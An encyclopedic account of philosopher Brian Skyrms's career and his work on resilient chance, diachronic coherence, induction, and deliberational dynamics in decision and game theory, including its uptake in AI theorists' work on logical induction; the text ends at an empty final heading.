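# Brian Skyrms: his career, his work on chance, deliberation and conventions, and its use in AI theory

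## Education, appointments, collaborators and honours

Brian Skyrms (born in Pittsburgh in 1938) is an American philosopher of science who has spent most of his career at the University of California, Irvine. He first worked on chance, the necessity of natural laws, and induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. He turned to rational decision in the 1980s and to the evolution of social norms and communication from the early 1990s. He uses probability throughout his work, and his later work also uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Some researchers in AI theory now cite his work.

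### From Lehigh to Irvine

Skyrms took degrees in economics (1960) and philosophy (1961) at Lehigh University. Two philosophers who taught him there, Adolf Grünbaum and Nicholas Rescher, moved to the University of Pittsburgh, and Skyrms followed them into its doctoral programme. This account comes from *Introduction* (Armendt and Zollman, 2010), which two of his former students wrote for a journal issue in his honour. Rescher supervised his dissertation, "The Concept of Physical Necessity". Armendt and Zollman date the PhD to 1965, but Skyrms's *Curriculum Vitae* gives 1964. The earlier year is probably right, since Eddie Yeghiayan's bibliography of Skyrms, compiled for the Irvine library, also dates the dissertation to 1964.

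In 1964 Skyrms published a short note on his teacher Grünbaum and teleological mechanisms (mechanisms that seem to aim at a goal). In 1968 he published a paper with Rescher, his other teacher, on how to evaluate explanations.

Skyrms first held one-year posts at San Fernando Valley State College (now California State University, Northridge), the University of Delaware and, as a visitor, the University of Michigan. During this time he published *Choice and Chance* (1966), a textbook of inductive logic that went through four editions and was translated into Portuguese, Italian and German. In 1967 the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus recruited him to the growing philosophy department at the University of Illinois at Chicago. He rose from assistant to full professor there in three years and stayed until 1980.

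Skyrms's papers from the Chicago period cover a wider range of subjects than his later reputation suggests. They include one on what it takes to know something (1967) and one on the liar paradox, the puzzle about sentences such as "this sentence is false" (1970). "Tractarian Nominalism" is a metaphysics paper from just after the move to Irvine. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong reprinted it in 1989 as an appendix to his own book on possibility. But Skyrms's main work continued what he had begun in his dissertation and led to *Causal Necessity*, published in 1980, the year he left for Irvine.

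At Irvine, Skyrms at first continued to work on probability and causation, and he and William Harper edited two volumes from a 1985 conference there on the subject. He held fellowships at Princeton (1987) and from the Guggenheim Foundation (1987–88) while he was working on decision-making, the subject of *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). He spent 1993–94 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Armendt and Zollman date his shift to social norms and communication to around this time. "Sex and Justice" (1994) became the first chapter of *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996).

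In 1997 Irvine made him a professor of economics as well as a distinguished professor of philosophy, and in 2000 he helped found its Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science. He said in a 2011 UC Irvine interview, *Extraordinarius winner shares his philosophy*, that for many years he and the biologist Francisco Ayala taught a philosophy of biology course that counted towards degrees in biology, the humanities and the social sciences. He also ran a seminar on social dynamics with Louis Narens and the mathematician Donald Saari.

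Stanford appointed him professor of philosophy in 2007, and at first he spent two academic quarters a year at Irvine and one at Stanford. Stanford now lists him as Honorary Faculty Emeritus, though its page also shows independent-study courses under his name for 2023–24. He still seems to hold his chair at Irvine, since UC Irvine's *Faculty Academy Members*, which covers elections up to 2025, marks many of his contemporaries as emeritus but not him.

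### Collaborators

For thirty years Skyrms wrote nearly everything alone. His CV lists only two joint articles before 1993, the one with Rescher and one with Ernest Sosa on necessity and the a priori. Joint papers became common after that, probably largely because of the subject matter. Work on models of evolving populations needs computer simulation, and then someone who can prove that the patterns in the simulations hold in general.

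The first of Skyrms's new collaborators was a student, Peter Vanderschraaf. Their "Deliberational Correlated Equilibria" (1993) is part of the work on decision and concerns players whose choices are linked, for instance because they respond to a common signal. A decade later the two published "Learning to Take Turns", on how players might come to alternate. Another student, Jason McKenzie Alexander, wrote "Bargaining with Neighbors" (1999) with Skyrms, on whether fair division spreads when people bargain only with those near them. Alexander and Skyrms worked together again in 2012, with the statistician Sandy Zabell, on how agents invent new signals.

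Skyrms did his research on networks with Robin Pemantle, a mathematician who works on random processes. Their "A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation" appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2000, as the inaugural article marking Skyrms's election to the academy. The agents in the model first meet at random. Each meeting is a game, and its payoff changes how likely the agents are to seek each other out again, so a network of regular partners forms as they learn. Skyrms and Pemantle argued that a network which changes in this way is more realistic than a fixed one and still simple enough to analyse. They later studied how long such processes take to settle, because a result that holds only in the infinitely long run may be of little use for understanding real groups.

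In the 2011 interview, Skyrms summarized this research without the mathematics. When people can choose their partners and change strategies slowly, cooperators find one another, and the rest start cooperating later. Cooperation tends to fail if the network is fixed and people have to adapt to it. He offered the early Hewlett-Packard only as an illustration, saying its founders had understood the value of a loose structure.

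Simon Huttegger, a colleague at Irvine, and Kevin Zollman, who took his doctorate there, worked with Skyrms on signaling games, in which one player knows something and another has to act on a message about it. In a 2010 paper, the three of them and Rory Smead, another of the doctoral students, examined when evolution leads the players to a perfect code and when it leaves them with a partly ambiguous one. Huttegger, Zollman and Skyrms later studied a very simple learning rule, "probe and adjust", in which an agent keeps repeating an act, occasionally tries another, and switches if the new one gives a better result. Philosophie.ch dates the published version of this study to 2014. Zollman and Skyrms also wrote a paper on the framing of social norms (2010).

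Skyrms moved from studying pairs to studying groups with Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco, who model cooperation mathematically. Their first joint paper, written with Max Souza (2009), dealt with collective tasks, such as a hunt, that succeed only if enough members take part. They found that when the population is not much larger than the group that hunts together, natural selection can run in the opposite direction from what the usual calculation, which assumes an infinite population, predicts. In a second paper (2011), players could exchange signals with no preset meaning before the game. Cooperators did better as the number of available signals grew, because they could use them to avoid being cheated.

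Jeffrey Barrett, also at Irvine, studies how simple rules can combine to form complex ones. He and Skyrms wrote "Self-Assembling Games", which PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, lists without a date. A companion paper on networks followed in 2019, with Aydin Mohseni as third author. That year Barrett and Skyrms also published a paper on whether signals can have the kind of content that sentences have. PhilPeople's *Department Members* lists both 2019 papers.

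Skyrms wrote *Ten Great Ideas about Chance* (2017) with Persi Diaconis, a Stanford mathematician and statistician, and *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020) with Louis Narens, his partner in the Irvine seminar. The second book is about the philosophical and psychological foundations of utility, the number that economists and decision theorists use for how much someone values an outcome. Skyrms had relied on this concept for decades.

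### Students

Nancy Cartwright was the first doctoral student on Skyrms's list and is probably still the best known. She finished at Chicago in 1971 with a dissertation on quantum mechanics and became a leading philosopher of science, with influential work on causation and on what scientific laws describe. Brad Armendt also took his degree from Chicago, three years after Skyrms had left. His 1983 thesis was on the foundations of causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about.

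The subjects of the Irvine theses follow Skyrms's own fairly closely. Through the 1980s they were rational choice and logic. Vanderschraaf then wrote on the origin of convention (1995), William Harms on evolutionary epistemology (1996), Alexander on the evolution of distributive justice (2000), Zollman on network epistemology (2007), Smead on the evolution of learning rules (2009) and Elliott Wagner on information transfer (2012). Network epistemology, which studies how the pattern of contacts among researchers affects what they learn as a community, has since become an active field of its own.

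The list in the CV ends in 2012, so it omits Cailin O'Connor. Skyrms and Kyle Stanford co-chaired the committee for her 2013 dissertation on categories, generalization and vagueness (O'Connor 2020, *Cailin OConnor CV*). She is now a professor in the same department, and UC Irvine describes her current project as a study of how unfair social norms emerge and affect scientific progress. She and James Weatherall wrote *The Misinformation Age* (2019), about how false beliefs spread.

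In March 2008 the department held a conference called SkyrmsFest at Laguna Beach for Skyrms's seventieth birthday. Six of the nine speakers were former students, including Cartwright and Zollman. The other three included Diaconis, whose talk is listed in the programme in UC Irvine's *Laguna Workshop* as "A Plea for help: Please Don't Stop Thinking About the Foundations of Probability".

### Honours

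Skyrms was elected to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1994, according to its *Brian Skyrms* entry. The National Academy of Sciences elected him on 27 April 1999, a much rarer distinction for a philosopher. Only two other philosophers were members at the time, Patrick Suppes of Stanford and W. V. Quine of Harvard, the Los Angeles Times reported in *UCI Professor Elected to Science Academy*. Skyrms had not known of the nomination, and said in a statement that his reaction was "stunned disbelief, since the academy doesn't normally elect philosophers". The National Academy of Sciences' *Brian Skyrms* entry lists him in the section for social and political sciences, with evolutionary biology as his second section and evolutionary game theory as his research interest.

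Also in 1999 he won the Lakatos Award for *Evolution of the Social Contract*. The award is a major one in the philosophy of science, but it goes only to books in that field, so the Irvine interviewer overstated its standing by calling it philosophy's most prestigious international prize.

Skyrms was president of the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association in 2000–2001 and of the Philosophy of Science Association from 2004 to 2006. His presidential addresses, "The Stag Hunt" and "Signals", were early versions of his books *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) and *Signals* (2010). He received the Paul Silverman Award for work on the foundations of ethics in 2006, gave a Tanner Lecture at Michigan in 2007, and received the Extraordinarius Award of the Irvine alumni association in 2011. In November 2016 the Philosophy of Science Association gave him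 its Hempel Award for lifetime achievement.

That last award prompted the interview. Asked to describe his work to a lay person, Skyrms said that nobody understood him when he said "evolutionary game theory", and that "evolution of the social contract" was better received. He also said that theorists of knowledge should study how information flows and worry less about how to define knowledge. He talked about signals among people, animals and single-celled organisms, but artificial intelligence did not come up. He did, however, contribute six pages on deliberation and games to a 1990 volume called *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*.

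### Basic terms

A *degree of belief* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident an agent is in a claim. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a degree of belief of 0.5 in rain. The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the same person values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a soaking at 0, and a walk with an umbrella at 6 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and taking it has 6, so it is better to take it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If two drivers meet on a narrow road and both keep right, neither does better by moving to the left alone. Both keeping left is also an equilibrium, and the definition gives no reason to prefer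 either one.

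## Chance, degrees of belief and learning from experience

### Laws and resiliency

"Copper conducts electricity" is a law of nature, but "Every coin in this pocket is a one-cent coin" is not, even if it is true. Since neither has exceptions, a law must be more than a regularity, and philosophers usually describe the difference as a kind of necessity. Skyrms wrote his dissertation about this necessity and worked out his answer in a 1977 article and then in *Causal Necessity* (1980), subtitled "A pragmatic investigation of the necessity of laws". He looked for the necessity in how people use and test laws rather than in a hidden bond between events.

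The answer rests on a measure that Skyrms called resiliency, which is high when a probability hardly moves as further relevant facts come in. As Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2017) sets it out in *The Double Life of Probability*, the definition is in effect:

resiliency of P(A) = 1 − the largest difference between P(A) and P(A given B)

P(A given B) is the probability of A assuming that B is true. B can be any combination of the relevant facts that is logically compatible with both A and its negation. Without that restriction, B could be the result of the experiment, and no probability between 0 and 1 would be very resilient.

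Suppose the probability of heads for a certain coin is 0.5. Learning about the weather, the table or the person tossing might raise it to 0.53 or lower it to 0.45, but nothing moves it further. The largest change is 0.05, so the resiliency is 0.95. Now suppose someone draws a coin blindly from a bag with one two-headed and one two-tailed coin. The probability of heads is again 0.5, but it goes to 1 or 0 as soon as we learn which coin it is, so the resiliency is only 0.5. The first probability looks like a fact about the coin and the way people toss it, while the second looks like a fact about our ignorance.

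The same measure separates laws from accidental regularities. The probability that a piece of copper conducts stays near 1 in almost any circumstances, but the probability that the next coin in a pocket is a one-cent coin drops once we learn that the pocket's owner has been shopping. Laws can therefore be more or less necessary.

Skyrms thought that a highly resilient probability could serve as objective chance, partly because of how scientists test laws. They follow what he called Bacon's rule of varying the circumstances, changing everything the law does not mention to see whether it still holds. On his account, a claim about chance is well confirmed when we think it likely that the correct probabilities make it highly resilient. The theory is also attractive because it adds nothing mysterious to the world. Bostrom, in *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability*, places Skyrms with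 the philosopher David Lewis in a tradition that tries to explain chances by the pattern of events, without irreducible tendencies behind them. Lewis, who borrowed the word "resilient", argued that someone certain that a coin is fair should still give heads a probability of 50% after hearing that duplicates of it landed heads 90% of the time.

Effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, have since put the word to practical use. An entry on *credal resilience* written for them cites the 1977 article. According to the entry, further information is usually worth more when our degrees of belief have low resilience, since it is more likely to change them.

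The main difficulty is deciding which facts are relevant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that anyone who knew the exact initial conditions of a toss could be certain how the coin would land, yet the objective probability of heads could still be 1/2. Skyrms's restriction does not exclude the initial conditions, because they are logically compatible with either outcome. If they count as relevant, the ordinary coin has a resiliency of 0.5, just like the coin from the bag.

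Skyrms could reply that resiliency is always relative to a chosen set of facts. That seems fine for a science that works at a fixed level of detail, but then a coin toss no longer has a single chance independent of what people choose to measure. Taking the largest change also makes the measure very sensitive. A hot cup of coffee will almost certainly cool, because it does so from nearly every arrangement of its molecules. If exact arrangements count as relevant, one freak arrangement from which the coffee would not cool brings the resiliency down to almost 0. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz keeps the general idea but measures resiliency differently, by taking one possible fact at a time and adding up the squared changes it makes to all the chances.

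### Coherence over time

Resiliency is about how far a probability moves when we learn something. Skyrms also used bets to study how it ought to move. In *Coherence*, he imagines a bookie who will buy or sell any bet at the price he thinks fair. The bookie sets a price of one ounce of gold on a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins a race, and the same price on a matching contract for Molly. But he sets a price of four ounces on a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer can buy the two separate contracts for two ounces, sell the bookie the combined one for four, and be two ounces ahead whichever horse wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Degrees of belief are *coherent* if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

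The bookie's mistake concerns beliefs held at one time. There is a similar argument, which goes back to Lewis, about how beliefs change. The standard rule for change is *conditioning*: on learning E, the new degree of belief in A should be the old P(A given E). Suppose a forecaster thinks it as likely as not that the barometer will fall tonight, and is 0.6 confident that it will rain tomorrow if it does. But the forecaster underrates barometers when the time comes, and after a fall will be only 0.4 confident of rain. A bookie who knows this sells the forecaster two tickets today:

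- One costs $60 and pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. The bookie refunds the price if the barometer does not fall.
- The other costs $10 and pays $20 if the barometer falls.

The forecaster considers both prices fair. If the barometer falls, the forecaster collects $20 and then thinks the rain ticket is worth $40, so the bookie buys it back at that price. The forecaster has paid $70 and received $60, a loss of $10. If the barometer does not fall, the forecaster also gets back $60 of the $70 and loses $10.

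This argument assumes that the bookie knows in advance how the forecaster will react. It also assumes that the forecaster learns something for certain, namely that the barometer has fallen. Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher of probability with whom Skyrms later edited two books, objected to the idea that learning always works like that. We often see a thing in bad light and end up more confident than before without being certain of anything. Jeffrey called his view *radical probabilism*. For simple cases he proposed a new rule:

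new P(A) = P(A given E) × new P(E) + P(A given not-E) × new P(not-E)

Suppose you find a scarf in a dark hallway. You are 0.9 confident that it is Ann's if it is red, and 0.2 confident if it is not. At first you are 0.5 confident that it is red, so your degree of belief that it is Ann's is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. A glance raises your confidence that it is red to 0.7. By Jeffrey's rule, your degree of belief that it is Ann's should rise to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.69. If you switched on the light and became certain that it was red, the rule would give 0.9, the same as ordinary conditioning.

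In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) showed when coherence requires this rule. He began with ordinary trade. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $3 today, and tomorrow oranges will cost $1 and apples either $1 or $2. You can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with the money and keep a dollar. Tomorrow one apple will buy the orange you owe, even if apples still cost only $1. Skyrms used the finance theorem that such free profit is possible exactly when today's prices lie outside the range spanned by tomorrow's possible prices. The theorem also applies to beliefs, because a degree of belief is like the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

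Suppose that tomorrow you will glance at the scarf, and that the day after you will find out whether it is red and learn nothing else. Your belief that it is Ann's will then be 0.9 or 0.2. Tomorrow's beliefs must be a weighted average of the beliefs you would have in those two cases, and Jeffrey's rule gives exactly these averages. If you might also learn something else from the glance, such as the scarf's length, the argument no longer works. Skyrms agreed with Jeffrey that you then don't have to follow the rule.

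Skyrms also derived a condition that does not depend on any particular kind of evidence:

P today(A, given that P tomorrow(A) will be r) = r

The proof again uses tickets. One pays $1 if tomorrow's degree of belief in A is r and A is true. The other pays $1 if tomorrow's degree of belief in A is r, whether or not A is true. Tomorrow, either both tickets are worthless, or the first is worth r dollars and the second is worth $1. So today the first must cost r times as much as the second, or a trader could profit from the difference. Today's degree of belief in A must therefore equal the average of the degrees you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each is. If you give a 1/4 chance to being 0.8 confident tomorrow and a 3/4 chance to being 0.4 confident, you should be 0.5 confident now.

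Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen had published versions of this principle in the 1980s. Skyrms's paper showed that it requires few assumptions. He assumed that everyone eventually finds out the truth and settles their bets, but he assumed nothing about how people learn. He also showed that, given some further technical assumptions, coherent agents must expect their beliefs to converge over an endless series of days.

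Dziurosz-Serafinowicz argues that chances should obey the same two conditions, because chances that violate them are less resilient than they could be. For example, if later facts will move a chance to either 0.4 or 0.8, a present chance of 0.9 is too high, because 0.8 would be closer to both.

### Hume's problem

None of this determines what anyone should believe at the start. David Hume asked what reason we have to expect the future to be like the past. Skyrms wrote about this problem in a 1965 paper, "On Failing to Vindicate Induction", a year before his textbook *Choice and Chance*. In *Ten Great Ideas about Chance*, his book with Diaconis, he drew an answer from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Schwarz explains and rejects this answer in *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*.

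Suppose you have seen 100 ravens and all were black. Laplace showed that if you think each raven has the same unknown chance of being black, and you start out treating every value of that chance as equally likely, you should now be about 99% confident that the next raven will be black. This assumes that such chances exist, but de Finetti showed that you do not need that assumption. If your degrees of belief are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability you give a sequence of ravens depends on how many are black but not on their order, you will reason exactly as if there were an unknown chance and you were learning its value. Skyrms added that weaker symmetries are also enough, and that anyone whose degrees of belief have symmetries of this kind will expect past frequencies to continue in some respect.

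Schwarz objects that the laws of probability do not require exchangeable beliefs. You could start out confident that you will see 100 black ravens and then a white one, and coherently still expect the white one after seeing the 100 black ones. Your beliefs can also be exchangeable about the wrong property. Call a raven "blight" if it is among the first 100 and black, or comes later and is white. After seeing 100 black ravens, someone whose beliefs are exchangeable about being blight will expect the next raven to be blight too, and therefore white.

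Schwarz gives another, stronger example. If you treat every possible colour sequence for 101 ravens as equally likely, then after seeing 100 black ravens you will still give the next one a 50% probability of being black. These beliefs are exchangeable in the ordinary sense, but they amount to being certain from the start that the chance is 1/2, which leaves nothing to learn. Learning from experience therefore requires an open mind about the chance as well as exchangeability, and the laws of probability require neither.

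Schwarz suspects that Skyrms would accept all this and say that people who reason in these strange ways are irrational only from our point of view. Schwarz calls that "capitulation", because he thinks someone who looks at all the evidence and concludes that the sun will explode before tomorrow is surely making a mistake. The nearest published reply, *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, predates the objection and concerns Jeffrey. It argues that one can consistently hold both that probabilities are subjective and that some probability judgments are better than others. This allows for a standard but doesn't supply the one Schwarz asks for.

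A better defence is probably to claim less. In "Grades of Inductive Skepticism" (2014), Skyrms held that little can be said to a complete sceptic, but that more limited kinds of scepticism are worth analysing. De Finetti's theorem gives us a reply to someone who shares our sense of which orderings do not matter and has an open mind about the frequencies, but still doubts that the past is any guide, though it gives us no reply to Hume.

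### Logical induction

AI theorists came to radical probabilism through a different problem, which was how a program should revise its degrees of belief as it computes. A program may not have computed whether a large number is prime, even though the answer follows from information it already has. Its degree of belief should change as it works on the question, but it has no new evidence to condition on. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed *logical induction*, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities work like market prices. Roughly, the requirement is that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

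In 2020 Abram Demski, who works on this kind of uncertainty, argued that the main lesson of logical induction was that rational agents may change their minds in ways that conditioning does not describe, as long as nobody can exploit the changes. He added that Jeffrey had already reached this conclusion without thinking about mathematics. Demski took most of this picture from Jeffrey: the name, the rejection of the assumption that evidence is certain, the rule for uncertain evidence, and the point that even this rule binds only agents who know in advance how they will react.

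Demski took the condition on future beliefs from Skyrms and pointed readers to the 2006 paper for the proof. Demski called it "strong self trust" and considered it slightly too strong, since logical induction replaces it with a weaker version. It can fail for a sentence such as "tomorrow your degree of belief in this sentence will be below 0.5". If you knew that your degree of belief tomorrow would be 0.6, you would know the sentence was false, so your degree of belief in it today should be 0, not 0.6. The condition also needs some limit on which future beliefs count. Demski's example is a psychedelic pill that rearranges your beliefs. You have no reason to trust those beliefs in advance, so the condition should cover only changes that come from reasoning you endorse, but Skyrms did not specify in his proof which changes those are.

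Demski also wanted beliefs to settle even when the agent has not considered the true hypothesis, which is more than Skyrms had proved. For example, an agent might be sure that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, when in fact the coin is fair. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, and the next toss raises one of them to 2/3. This goes on forever. Skyrms's result about beliefs settling down does not rule this out, because it covers only what the agent must expect, and this agent is certain that the coin is not fair. A critic replied that Demski's argument for the stronger requirement relied on logical induction, not on radical probabilism itself. Demski largely agreed, and described radical probabilism as an easier way into the subject.

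The same critic asked what is left of the theory once it no longer requires conditioning. Demski answered by listing different versions of radical probabilism, including Jeffrey's own, logical induction and Skyrms's model of deliberation. In Skyrms's model, an agent may keep revising its beliefs about what it will do as long as each revision is an improvement.

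## Decision as a process of deliberation

### Newcomb's problem

Skyrms came to the model of deliberation on Demski's list through a dispute about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the problem, you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, or both. Yesterday a very good predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

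Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the million is there with probability 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. Then one box is worth $900,000 and both are worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = $101,000, so on this theory you should take one. Causal decision theorists answer that your choice can't change what is already in the box, so you get $1,000 more by taking both, whatever is there.

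Skyrms gave the causal rule one of its standard forms. List the possible states of the world that you cannot influence and that, together with your act, settle the outcome. Work out what the act is worth in each state, and weight these values by how probable you now think each state is:

U(A) = P(K₁) × value of A in K₁ + P(K₂) × value of A in K₂ + …

In Newcomb's problem, the states are "the million is there" and "the box is empty". If you give the million a probability of m, the causal rule values taking one box at m × $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000 more, whatever m is. The evidential rule replaces P(K), the probability of a state, with P(K given A), the probability of that state given the act. Skyrms (1990) acknowledged in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that the causal rule needs more input, because someone has to judge which facts are outside the agent's influence before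 applying the formula.

### Death in Damascus

The causal rule gives steady advice in Newcomb's problem, but not in every problem. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper showed this in 1978 with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, but Death finds him there because the appointment book listed Aleppo all along. Suppose the man knows that Death filled in the book weeks ago, using reliable predictions of where he would be. If he leans towards Aleppo, he has reason to think the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks better, but once he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

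*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces Skyrms's own example of this kind, the "mean demon", to a 1982 article. In the 1990 version, the demon predicts which of two acts you will do and arranges things to hurt you. You lose 50 if you do act 1 and the demon predicted it, 100 if you do act 2 and the demon predicted it, and nothing if the demon was wrong. Neither act is *ratifiable*, Jeffrey's word for an act that still looks best when you assume you will do it.

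### The model

Skyrms treated this wavering as a process that he could describe mathematically, and called it deliberational dynamics. The full account is in his book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), and Skyrms even included an appendix called "Deliberational Dynamics on Your Personal Computer". The deliberator begins with a probability for each of their own acts and then repeats these steps:

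1. Work out from these probabilities how likely each state of the world is. If I will probably go to Aleppo, Death is probably there.
2. Calculate the expected utility of each act by the causal rule.
3. Calculate the value of the present mixture, which is the average of those utilities weighted by the probabilities of the acts.
4. Raise the probabilities of acts that beat the mixture, and lower others to make room.

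The Nash rule is one way of doing the last step. Skyrms adapted it from a construction that the mathematician John Nash had used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a set of lectures, gives it as:

new p(A) = (k × p(A) + gain of A) / (k + sum of all gains)

The gain of an act is the amount by which it beats the present mixture, or zero if it doesn't. The number k measures caution, and a larger k makes the probabilities change more slowly.

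Suppose escaping is worth 1 and meeting Death is worth 0, Death always predicts correctly, k is 1, and the man starts 0.8 confident that he will go to Aleppo. Death is then in Aleppo with probability 0.8, so Aleppo is worth 0.2 and Damascus 0.8. The mixture is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Damascus has a gain of 0.48 and Aleppo has none, so the new probability of Aleppo is 0.8 / 1.48, or about 0.54. It falls to about 0.52 in the next round and eventually settles at 0.5, where both cities are worth the same, so neither has a gain.

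With k at 10, the first step would take him from 0.8 to just 0.76. With k at 0.1, he would jump to 0.14, then back to 0.88, and keep swinging. So whether a deliberator who moves in separate steps settles depends on how cautious they are. Armendt notes that this problem disappears if the probabilities change continuously, or if the steps shrink suitably over time.

The Nash rule has the same resting points as every other rule that "seeks the good". Skyrms said a rule does this if it raises the probability of an act only when that act beats the mixture, and raises the combined probability of all the acts that beat the mixture, if there are any. In the 1990 version of the mean demon, the resting point is a probability of 2/3 for act 1, because each act then has an expected loss of about 33.

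Skyrms argued that an agent may have reason to keep deliberating after a first calculation shows which option looks best, because thinking can produce information. If further thinking takes no time or effort and has some chance of changing the decision for the better, a coherent agent should continue. The argument is weaker for people, because thinking usually takes time they could use for other things.

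### Several players

In a game, the states of the world that matter to each player are the other players' actions. In Skyrms's model, each player works through the others' calculations, sees where those calculations would lead, and adjusts their own beliefs about the others to match. He called this updating by emulation.

Pacuit works through the first round of an example that can be told as a story about two friends who want to spend the evening together. She would rather go to a concert, and he would rather see a film. Each gets 2 for being together at their own favourite, 1 for being together at the other's, and 0 for being apart. At the start, her probability of going to the concert is 0.2 and his is 0.4. With k at 10, hers rises to 0.21 and his falls to 0.38 after one round. If we continue the calculation, hers keeps rising for a few rounds while his keeps falling. Once his drops below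 1/3, the film looks better to her too, and both become practically certain to see it, which is a Nash equilibrium.

Skyrms proved that this correspondence is general, under strong assumptions. All players must start from the same probabilities for everyone's acts, use rules that seek the good, and update by emulation. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The players are then at rest exactly when their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. A probability of 0.5 in such an equilibrium can be what everyone believes about a player who hasn't decided, rather than the chance that a player's coin toss produces an act.

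Game theorists had mostly assumed that rational players would reach an equilibrium, and the result explains why they would. But it does not explain where the starting probabilities come from, and Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, showed that these probabilities can lead players to the wrong equilibrium. In his game, you can take a safe 0.6 or enter by playing left or right. The other player learns only that you have entered, and wants to match your move. Your payoff from left is 1 if the other player answers left and 0 otherwise. Your payoff from right is 0.8 if the other player answers left and 0.2 otherwise.

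Harper argues that you would never enter and play right, since a player who anticipated this would also play right and leave you with 0.2. So if you enter, the other player should assume you played left and play left too. You should therefore enter and get 1. But if everyone starts with equal probabilities, left and right each look worth only 0.5 to you. You drift towards staying out for a safe 0.6, and the other player continues to give left and right equal probability. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but players who thought about each other's reasons would not choose it.

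Whether deliberation settles on a Nash equilibrium also depends on who plays whom. *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* shows that players who interact only with their neighbours can settle on probabilities that match no Nash equilibrium of the game.

### Can deliberation reconcile the two rules?

Jeffrey and Ellery Eells hoped that deliberation would bring the evidential rule into line with the causal one. Eells argued that the predictor in Newcomb's problem must rely on something in you that also causes your choice. If you are rational, this common cause can affect your choice only through your beliefs and desires. So once you know your beliefs and desires, taking one box gives you no further evidence about the million, and the evidential rule also favours taking both. Jeffrey similarly argued that the beliefs that count are the ones you hold at the end of deliberation.

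In 1982 Skyrms granted that this evidence fades but showed that the conclusion did not follow. Under the evidential rule, taking one box is better than taking both only if the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher when you take one, because a 0.001 chance of a million dollars is worth $1,000. Suppose, as Skyrms did, that this difference in probability shrinks smoothly to zero as you become certain of either act. While you are undecided the difference is large, so you lean towards one box. As you become more certain it shrinks, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts are equally good and you stop. You are then nearly sure to take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". You end up certain of taking both only if you were almost certain of it at the start.

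Skyrms later proved a more general result with a "nice demon", who rewards you for doing what the demon predicted. If the prediction was right, you get 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. Otherwise you get nothing. You are sure that the demon is right, and you start out 0.9 confident that you will do act 1. By the evidential rule, act 2 is worth twice as much as act 1 throughout deliberation. But if you end up certain that you will do act 1, you are also certain that the demon predicted act 1, so by the causal rule act 2 is worth nothing. Skyrms concluded that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation makes the two rules agree in the end for every coherent starting point. He allowed that they might still agree for special kinds of agents, if someone could argue that such agents should never start from beliefs like these.

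Eells replied with a different model, in which an agent who feels pressed to decide avoids staying undecided. Huttegger objects that evidential decision theory doesn't take into account how hurried an agent is, so Eells's model amounts to a new theory. Huttegger instead drops Skyrms's assumption that the gap closes only as you become certain of an act. In his version, the gap closes as you deliberate, whichever act you are leaning towards, and it keeps closing even when the two acts tie. You may lean towards taking one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001 you start to lean the other way and end up taking both.

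Huttegger acknowledges that this has limits. It works if you believe that only your beliefs, desires and decision rule determine what you do. If you think the predictor knows something about you that you could not discover by thinking, the gap may never close enough, and you may still take one box.

The repair also doesn't extend easily to Death in Damascus. In a version where surviving has a utility of 10 and fleeing reduces utility by 1, a causal deliberator facing a perfect predictor settles on a 0.45 probability of fleeing. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, found that Huttegger's evidential deliberator usually becomes certain of either staying or fleeing, depending on their initial beliefs. Evidential and causal deliberation match only if the gap closes in a particular way and at the right speed, which Khan reasonably calls forced. Skyrms's negative conclusion therefore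 still seems right for the general case, though Huttegger's repair works for the best-known example.

### What should the man do?

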